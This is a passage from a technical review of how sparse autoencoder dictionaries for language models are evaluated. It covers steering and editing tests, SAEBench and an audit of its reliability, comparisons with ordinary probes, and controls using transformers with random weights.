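| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they applied the filter. Filtering improved the score over their own unfiltered run by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for DiffMean, LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. The filtered SAE scores therefore show that some latents steer well, but they don't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept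 a user might choose.

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the latent was active, and matched the latent with the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but remained below prompting. Latents chosen without the output score did only slightly worse.

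LoRA's score is not directly comparable because it comes from AxBench's original concepts. Stack Exchange tags may be easier, and prompting also did better on them than on the automatic descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the 50 best matches and tuned the strength separately for each latent. However, steering with latents nearly matched prompting on whether answers contained the concept. This suggests that the human tags were much better descriptions of the latents' effects than the automatic ones.

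Prompting controls the model best in all of these experiments, so it is still the simple choice for someone who only wants control. But it reveals nothing about features, so it is a poor standard for judging them. DiffMean is a fairer comparison because it too adds a single direction to the activations. Well-chosen SAE latents can match or beat DiffMean, but finding them requires either labelled data or an intervention on each latent.

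### Changing the country but not the language

A feature that controls one attribute should not affect others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this on five kinds of things, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. The attributes of a city are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose we want to test a candidate set of latents for the country of a city. We would proceed as follows:

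1. Give the model "Tokyo is a large city" and record the candidate latents' strengths on the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Give the model "Paris is in the country of" and set the same latents to the recorded strengths on "Paris". The model should now answer "Japan" instead of "France".
3. Make the same edit in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The new strengths come from a real prompt, so each edited latent has a value it can take. The combination of values may still be unnatural, because most of the activation continues to represent Paris.

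Huang and colleagues define two scores. The cause score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new value for the target attribute, here "Japan". The isolation score is the share of edits after which the model still gives the old value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two.

For example, suppose the country changes on 90% of prompts, the language stays the same on 40%, and each of the other four attributes stays the same on 90%. The cause score is 0.90, the isolation score is (0.40 + 4 × 0.90)/5 = 0.80, and the final score is the average of the two, 0.85. The final score looks good even though the edit usually changes the language, so a researcher who cares about one pair of attributes has to check that pair separately.

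Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, either on new entities or on new prompt wordings:

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

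DAS learns a subspace by making edits during training and adjusting the subspace until the target answer changes. The multi-task version also trains the other answers to stay the same, so its objective closely matches the test. Its first place is therefore unsurprising, although the test used entities or wordings it had not seen in training.

The baseline for these scores is roughly 50%, the final score of an edit that did nothing. Because the test uses facts that the model normally gets right, such an edit would have a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1. The SAE scored slightly below this baseline. Its reconstruction error may be part of the reason, since it could change the model's answers even when the edit left every latent unchanged. The SAE was also small by current standards, with 16,384 latents for 4,096-dimensional activations, and Huang and colleagues trained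 it on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test to newer SAEs by training a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. This makes it easier for an SAE to score well, but the supervised search can also build a useful edit from latents that mean little individually. SAEs with partly random weights can score about as well as fully trained ones.

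A low score also doesn't always indicate a flaw in the dictionary. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, and even multi-task DAS could not separate them fully. Language and continent, though, could vary separately. Llama 2 probably represents some attributes together, and if so, a dictionary that separated them perfectly would misdescribe the model.

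The isolation score also requires that an edit to a city's country leave its continent unchanged, even when the new country is on a different continent. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that reasoned consistently from the edited fact would change both answers. The test counts this as a failure of isolation, whether the edit changed the continent directly or changed only the country and the model inferred the continent from it.

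### Predicting the effects of edits in a circuit

Researchers can test features more strictly by predicting how several of them interact. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder, a variant of the transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Together, the latents can replace every MLP in the model, but the attention heads remain.

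The best of these replacement models for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original roughly half the time. Replacing every MLP is much harder than splicing in one reconstruction because errors accumulate. If each layer's replacement independently preserved the top prediction 96% of the time, all 18 together would preserve it only 48% of the time. The real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why an SAE that barely changes the model's predictions at one layer might still be part of a poor account of the whole model.

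Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, and add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence for the latents. The correction does make the interactions between latents simpler, because with attention and normalisation fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is the first latent's strength multiplied by a constant weight. An attribution graph shows the largest of these effects, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

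Researchers can test the graph's predictions on the original model. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then used it to find Austin. When they replaced the activity of the Texas latents with that of California latents, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is better evidence than only getting the model to mention California would be, because it shows that the later steps still worked and produced the new state's capital.

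Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph does not explain why the model attended to particular words, and the error terms can carry effects that no latent explains. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These successes support particular mechanisms on particular prompts, but are weaker evidence about the millions of other latents in the dictionary.

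### Edits that use an unusual pathway

The main objection to all of these tests is that an edit can produce the expected behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda make this argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It concerns subspace patching, which copies one part of an activation from another prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. For a single direction v of length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

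x′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

Suppose A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B is "The Colosseum is in". Let c be a direction along which the activation differs between the two prompts, at 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but which later layers ignore. Let q be a perpendicular direction that later layers would respond to by predicting "Paris", but which is at zero on both prompts. Now patch along the direction halfway between them, v = (c + q)/√2. The difference in v is √2, so

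x′ = −c + √2 × (c + q)/√2 = q

The edit has activated q, and the model predicts "Paris". Yet patching either c or q alone would have no effect, because later layers do not use c, and q has the same value on both prompts. The direction v contains information about the city and can control the answer, but the model never used it to pass that information on. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that the same problem can occur with subspaces of more than one dimension.

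A method like DAS is particularly prone to this problem because it searches for any direction that produces the desired answer. Ordinary SAEs are not trained on the model's output, so their training does not directly favor such combinations. But choosing latents by their effects, training a mask over them, or training an SAE end to end reintroduces a search guided by the output. Braun and colleagues noted a similar risk when they added the later activations to their loss.

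In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and co-authors, several of whom had developed DAS, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition of an illusion, so a test based on it can reject explanations that both sides would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their subspaces.

An edit can include a component that later layers ignore without being illusory. Suppose the example is changed so that the activation is v on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −v on the Colosseum prompt. The direction v still contains c, which later layers ignore, but q now varies between the prompts too. Patching v turns the Colosseum's activation into exactly the one the model normally has for the Eiffel Tower, so the edit uses the usual pathway. To distinguish this case from the original one, researchers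 have to check whether the part that affects the output also varies on ordinary prompts. They still need this check despite the reply, though the original objection does not show how often real edits would fail it.

Even when an edit uses the normal pathway, its effect doesn't identify a single direction. For a small edit of size α along d, the change in any one output score is approximately αg·d, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. Adding to d any vector perpendicular to g leaves this value unchanged. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so there are 2,303 linearly independent vectors perpendicular to g. Measuring more outputs on more prompts rules out some directions, and selective tests like RAVEL rule out more, but a range of directions with nearly the same effects can still remain.

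Steering experiments show the same ambiguity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions closely resemble a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. If several neighbouring latents all make a model write about baseball, steering cannot establish which of them, if any, is a single unit in the model's computation. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the model's behaviour under the conditions of the test, but a dictionary can pass many such tests even if it divides the model's activity into the wrong features.

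## Benchmark suites and whether their scores can be trusted

A dictionary can pass any one of the tests described so far and still be wrong in some respect. Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should use a range of measures because no single one is ideal. Their benchmark suite, SAEBench, combines eight tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and ran the suite on them.

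| Test | What a high score requires |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a written description when a latent is active |
| Sparse probing | One or a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | First-letter latents are active on all the words they should cover |
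| RAVEL | An edit changes one fact, such as a city's country, and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing one concept's latents harms the classifier for that concept and no other |

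Karvonen and colleagues decided against combining the results into a single score. The tests differ in scale and noise, and users need different things from an SAE, so any weighting would be arbitrary.

### Written descriptions of latents

SAEBench scores automated interpretability much as Korznikov and colleagues scored the neurons of the Sparse Transformer. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of each of 1,000 latents, chosen at random from those that are sometimes active. A language model then uses the description to judge which of 14 further passages activate the latent. Ten of these passages are random, two activate the latent very strongly, and two come from the rest of its activation range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the latents.

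Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a judge that always answered "none" would score about 0.71, as long as the random passages did not activate the latent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured a score of 0.84 for a published SAE on Gemma 2 2B, which is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score.

Averaging scores over latents can also hide a problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that the average gives no extra weight to very frequently active latents. Suppose 990 of an SAE's 1,000 latents are clear but each is active on only one token in a thousand, while the other ten are unclear and each is active on half of all tokens. The average would be excellent, yet about five of the six latents active on a typical token would be unclear. Smith and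 colleagues therefore experimented with weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

A low score for a single latent is also ambiguous, because the latent may have no clear meaning or GPT-4o-mini may have described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to explanation-based scores for this reason. They also question the assumption that every interpretable latent can be described briefly.

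Their alternative, intruder detection, skips the description. A judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent at similar strengths, and has to pick out the fifth, the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents themselves, from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other four passages were among those that activated the latent most strongly.

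Across these latents, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy at the same task correlated with human accuracy at 0.84, while a description-based score similar to SAEBench's correlated at only 0.50. This supports the objection, but the comparison favours intruder detection because Claude did the same task as the humans.

Intruder detection still depends on the judge's skill. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time. Neither method would reliably detect absorption, because few of the passages would contain the cases that a latent misses.

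### Finding and removing known concepts

Sparse probing starts with labelled texts, such as biographies of nurses and of people in other professions. Researchers average each latent's activation over each text, then compare the averages for texts with and without the concept. They keep the k latents with the largest differences, train a logistic regression classifier on them, and measure its accuracy on new texts. SAE training doesn't use these labels, so high accuracy with k = 1 means that the SAE has learned a latent close to the concept.

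SAEBench includes 35 sparse probing tasks, from five datasets covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. If each probe uses one latent (k = 1), the tasks together use at most 35 latents, or about 0.05% of a dictionary with 65,536, so even a perfect result would leave nearly all of the dictionary untested.

SCR tests whether the SAE has kept two concepts apart, such as profession and gender:

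1. Train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. It will probably learn to rely on gender as well as profession.
2. Train a second classifier to detect gender, and find the n latents that contribute most to its answers.
3. Set those latents to zero and run the first classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.
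4. Calculate how much of the lost accuracy returns:

SCR = (A_removed − A_biased) / (A_fair − A_biased)

Here A_biased and A_removed are the first classifier's accuracy before and after removing the latents, and A_fair is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.95, the SCR score is 0.12/0.30, or 0.40.

TPP extends the idea to several concepts. Researchers train one classifier for each of five professions, find the n latents that contribute most to each classifier, and set them to zero. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the targeted profession minus the average fall for the others. If removing the attorney latents lowers accuracy on attorneys by 20 percentage points and on every other profession by 2, the result for attorneys is 0.18.

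Both tests remove latents instead of strengthening them. Karvonen and colleagues reason that strengthening a few latents can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, whereas removing a few eliminates the concept only if those few contain all of it. However, both tests measure the effect on classifiers that researchers trained, so neither shows whether the language model itself uses the latents.

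### How the types of SAE ranked

On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200. In that range, they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher who compared SAEs only by reconstruction at a given L0 would have rejected the type that did best on most of the other tests.

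Wider SAEs recovered more of the loss and had higher automated interpretability scores. But most types did worse on absorption and SCR as they got wider, whereas Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption.

The ranking also depended on sparsity and model size. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead at an L0 above 200, where ReLU SAEs, the oldest type, did best at sparse probing with one latent. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work.

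### SAEs against ordinary probes

Comparing SAEs only with one another cannot show whether any of them is better than a simpler method. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues called performance on practical tasks "a robust signal of usefulness" when they announced SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to probing, where the simpler method is a probe trained directly on the activations.

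An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so a probe on the latents cannot have information that the activation lacks. In practice, it could still do better than a probe on the activation. If the latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might need less data and be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore focused on difficult conditions, where this advantage should matter most.

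One study compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or athletes who play basketball. It used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method that did best on validation data, as a researcher would, and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. For label noise and changed inputs, where validation data would be misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

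| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing, with up to 1,024 training examples | Selected for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in the average score |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels replaced by wrong ones | No average gain |
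| Changed inputs | Eight tasks, with changes such as a different language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

Adding a method can lower the average test score, because a probe that does well on the validation data by luck may replace a better one.

One task with changed inputs was to detect the phrase "living room" in English, with the test examples in a different language. The SAE probe for this task used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Removing the latents that a language model judged less relevant raised the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, so irrelevant latents explain part of the failure on both. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe for a third task needed all eight latents.

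In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they repeatedly got promising results from SAEs until they found a stronger baseline. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. SAE probes that combine latents from many tokens can look better than a probe on the last token's activation, but much of the advantage disappears when the ordinary probe can also use many tokens.

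Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on one task of practical importance, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. Some of their prompts hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. They trained probes on layer 20 of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B using 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests absent from the training set.

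Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean the data. The latents chosen by the probes revealed formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, which the team then removed. The cleaner data may also have helped the ordinary probes. After this project and similar results elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority, though it expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

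### What failure at a practical task implies

A dictionary of a model's true features could fail this task. Suppose the model has no feature for harmful intent, only 50 weaker ones for things like weapons, secrecy and threats. A perfect dictionary would have a latent for each. A probe limited to 20 latents would miss at least 30, while an ordinary probe can add up all 50. Smith and colleagues accept that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended.

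Another of their results is harder to explain this way. Linear probes trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, also did significantly worse on the new kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent, so its dictionary was incomplete, though the directions it did contain could still have been correct.

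Success would be just as hard to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims: that a method recovers the true features, that people can understand them, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for a task. They note that a good predictor isn't necessarily a variable the model uses, as the part-of-speech probes in BERT also showed.

Practical failures are therefore better evidence about whether to use SAEs than about whether SAEs find the model's features. Smith and colleagues consider no single negative result decisive, but they argue that if SAEs were a major advance, tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods should be easier to find.

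### How much scores change between runs

Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks later became part of SAEBench as a second version of sparse probing. Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, then audited six of its tests: both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. He set five requirements for a good score:

- It should rise with the SAE's true quality, where that is known.
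- It should improve as the SAE trains.
- It should stay nearly the same when researchers repeat the test on the same SAE.
- It should differ between SAEs by much more than its own random variation.
- It should rank SAEs in the same order when researchers change a setting that ought not to matter.

To measure random variation, Chanin ran each test five times on one published SAE with 65,536 latents. If s is the standard deviation of a score between runs, the difference between single runs on two equally good SAEs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With only five runs to estimate s, the 95% threshold is 2.78 times this value:

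smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, original five datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
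| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 10 latents removed, the formula gives a threshold of 0.039, which is higher than the average score of 0.025, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from such a comparison. Averaging several runs lowers these thresholds.

RAVEL's cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 across runs, but their average, which is the final score, had a standard deviation of only 0.001. When one component rose, the other must have fallen by nearly the same amount. Some runs apparently find edits that change the target fact more often but also disturb other facts more. The final score is therefore reliable, but a single run's score on one component varies too much to be used for comparing SAEs.

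Repeating a test on one SAE does not show how much scores depend on the SAE's training run, so Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts. The variants differed only in how many of the nested dictionaries each training step used. The choice of variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Four of these were basic measures such as squared error, two came from the 113-task version of sparse probing, and one was RAVEL's final score.

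Flaws in the benchmarks may not entirely explain why they failed to separate the variants. The variants differed consistently in reconstruction but may have been equally good in other respects, in which case a good test should not separate them. Either way, a small improvement on SAEBench from a single training run is weak evidence that a new design is better.

### Scores that fall during training

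Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 27 points during training. Most scores rose, including TPP when the test removed 10 or fewer latents, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At the faster rate, an SAE would lose about 0.09 between 100 million tokens and the end of training, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

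Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the scores are faulty, since they would otherwise imply that training makes an SAE worse. But training can make an SAE worse in some ways. Absorption can increase as training continues, which should make it harder to isolate gender in a few latents. This would fit the SCR scores with 10 latents, which fell for the BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption. A falling score is therefore a reason for suspicion, but only a comparison with known features can show that the score is wrong.

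### Benchmarks on planted features

For that comparison, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, whose activations contain 16,384 planted features in known directions. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, each with 4,096 latents, covering five SAE types and seven L0 levels. He then built versions of three benchmarks from the planted features. A sparse probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. In SCR, one planted feature replaced profession and another replaced gender.

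Chanin compared the results with MCC, the average cosine between learned directions and the true ones they are paired with. This table gives the rank correlations across the 35 SAEs, where 1 means that a benchmark puts them in the same order as MCC and −1 means the reverse order:

| Test | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
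| Sparse probing for combinations of features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth reasonably well but saturated too early. Although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, accuracy on single features with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so a much better dictionary could hardly have scored higher.

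TPP had no correlation with MCC when it removed 10 latents. Removing 500 raised the correlation to 0.60, but TPP also fell during training on Gemma at that setting. At every setting, TPP was negatively correlated with F1, which measures whether latents are active at the right times.

A score can rank imperfect dictionaries in roughly the right order and still rank a perfect one below some of them. With 10 latents removed, SCR has a correlation of 0.65, close to that of sparse probing. But when Chanin tested an oracle, a dictionary containing the exact directions and strengths of the first 4,096 planted features, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

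The fixed number of removals may explain this. If a dictionary has one latent for the misleading feature, removing ten latents also removes nine others, and the classifier may need some of them. A worse dictionary that spreads the feature over ten latents loses nothing else. Removing 500 latents would penalize a good dictionary more, which would fit the correlation changing from positive to negative.

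SCR's correlation with MCC also varied with the synthetic data, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variations of SynthSAEBench. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so these correlations are imprecise. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

This weakens SAEBench's ranking, because SCR and TPP are two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. They still lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, though researchers designed them to reduce absorption. They also had the best MCC and F1 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with planted features, which is more direct evidence in their favour.

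### What the more reliable scores leave out

In another check, Chanin took a published SAE on Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but had another latent's direction. He also replaced the encoder and decoder with random ones, keeping L0 almost the same. To save computation, he used shortened versions of some tests, so the scores differ from those above:

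| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, original datasets, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

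Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so shuffling the directions does not change their scores. Sparse probing must therefore correlate with MCC because SAEs with better directions tend to have better encoders too. A high score on either test is not direct evidence that a latent's direction is the one the model uses. The random SAE also scores far above zero on both tests, and its automated interpretability score is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "none".

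RAVEL depends on the directions, and its final score varied little between runs and rose during training. But Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against the planted features in SynthSAEBench, which has no language model for RAVEL to edit and no text for an automated interpretability judge to read. Chanin still recommends both tests because they were fairly consistent, but a consistent score can measure the wrong thing.

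## Controls with random weights and random directions

In Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights achieved about two-thirds of a trained SAE's gain over guessing on the original sparse probing tasks. A score therefore means little until researchers know what score the same test gives when there is little or nothing to find. They can measure this with a randomised control, repeating the test with part of the model or the dictionary randomised.

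Passing a test is strong evidence that a dictionary is good only if worthless dictionaries rarely pass it. Suppose half of all dictionaries are good, half are worthless, and good ones pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a dictionary is good from 50% to 90% if worthless ones pass 10% of the time, but only to 51% if they pass 85% of the time.

Randomising the model's weights removes everything the model has learned but doesn't change the input text. If an SAE scores as well on the random model as on the trained one, the score may reflect only the text. Randomising part of the SAE instead doesn't change the model or its activations. If the partly random SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, a high score doesn't show that training found the right directions or activation patterns.

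### Transformers with random weights

As an early control, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quotes their result. Many latents were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text.

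Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at many depths, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. Each SAE saw 100 million tokens of web text. They compared five versions of each model, which differed in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the first layer:

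| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The random weights from which Pythia's training began | Random but fixed for each token |
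| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

For each of 100 latents per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on passages that activated the latent. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

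The trained and random models had similar scores, much closer to each other than to the noise control's. The result changed little when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion tokens, or varied the number of latents and how many were active. On Pythia-1B, they also tried an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the others did, but its interpretability score was about the same.

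Explained variance did not reliably separate trained from random models either. Loss recovered cannot be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

Heap and colleagues first published the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the revised version, they make the narrower claim that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, though SAEs on trained models may still find them. The experiments cover only one family of models and use one language model to write the descriptions.

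### Why random networks give readable latents

A transformer with random weights is still a fixed function of its input. Unless the embeddings are noise, each token starts with the same vector every time it occurs, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Activations for the same token can therefore stay close together through many random layers, and an SAE can reconstruct them with few active latents by giving the token its own latent.

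A latent that is active on a single token is easy to describe, and one participant in the forum thread points out that "active on this token" is a simple hypothesis for a language model to test. All the latents that Heap and colleagues show from random versions of Pythia-6.9B are of this kind. One was active on "trainers", another on "tasks", and a third on the fragment "lat", which occurs in "latimes" and the surname "Dovlatov". These latents come from layers 12, 24 and 28, so the identity of a token can survive many random layers.

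The size of the SAEs probably helped too. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so its SAEs had about 262,000 latents, or about five for each token in its vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Pythia-70M's SAEs had about 33,000, fewer than one per token. Interpretability scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. This is consistent with larger SAEs having room for more single-token latents.

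Heap and colleagues also considered whether sparse structure in the input can pass through random weights. It can pass through a single matrix, which turns a sum of a few feature directions into a sum of equally few new directions with the same strengths. An SAE could therefore find sparse structure in the output of a random matrix when that structure came entirely from the input.

A non-linear layer breaks this exact relation, so they tested one. They generated activations from 512 planted features, following the recipe of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, and passed them through a random two-layer MLP. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise of equal mean and variance. Before the MLP, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the planted data than the noise. After it, the difference was much smaller, so the random MLP seems to turn even noise into outputs that an SAE can represent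 sparsely. GloVe vectors, an older set of word embeddings, also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

Sparse structure in a random transformer's activations could come from the text or from the random layers. Heap and colleagues leave open which source matters more. In either case, an SAE's success at sparse reconstruction would not show that the model had learned anything.

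### What separated trained models from random ones

Heap and colleagues suspected that the SAEs on trained models had learned more complex latents, and that the average scores hid the difference. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, across the passages that activate it most strongly. The entropy of this distribution is

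H = −sum of pₜ log pₜ

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero. A latent whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Average entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. This fits the idea that trained layers combine tokens into more abstract properties, whereas random layers mostly preserve the tokens.

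The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of a good latent. Its latents were active on many unrelated tokens, and descriptions of them were poor predictors of when they would be active. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against interpretability score for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the random models, latents active on a wider variety of tokens tended to have lower scores. Only the trained model had a group of latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

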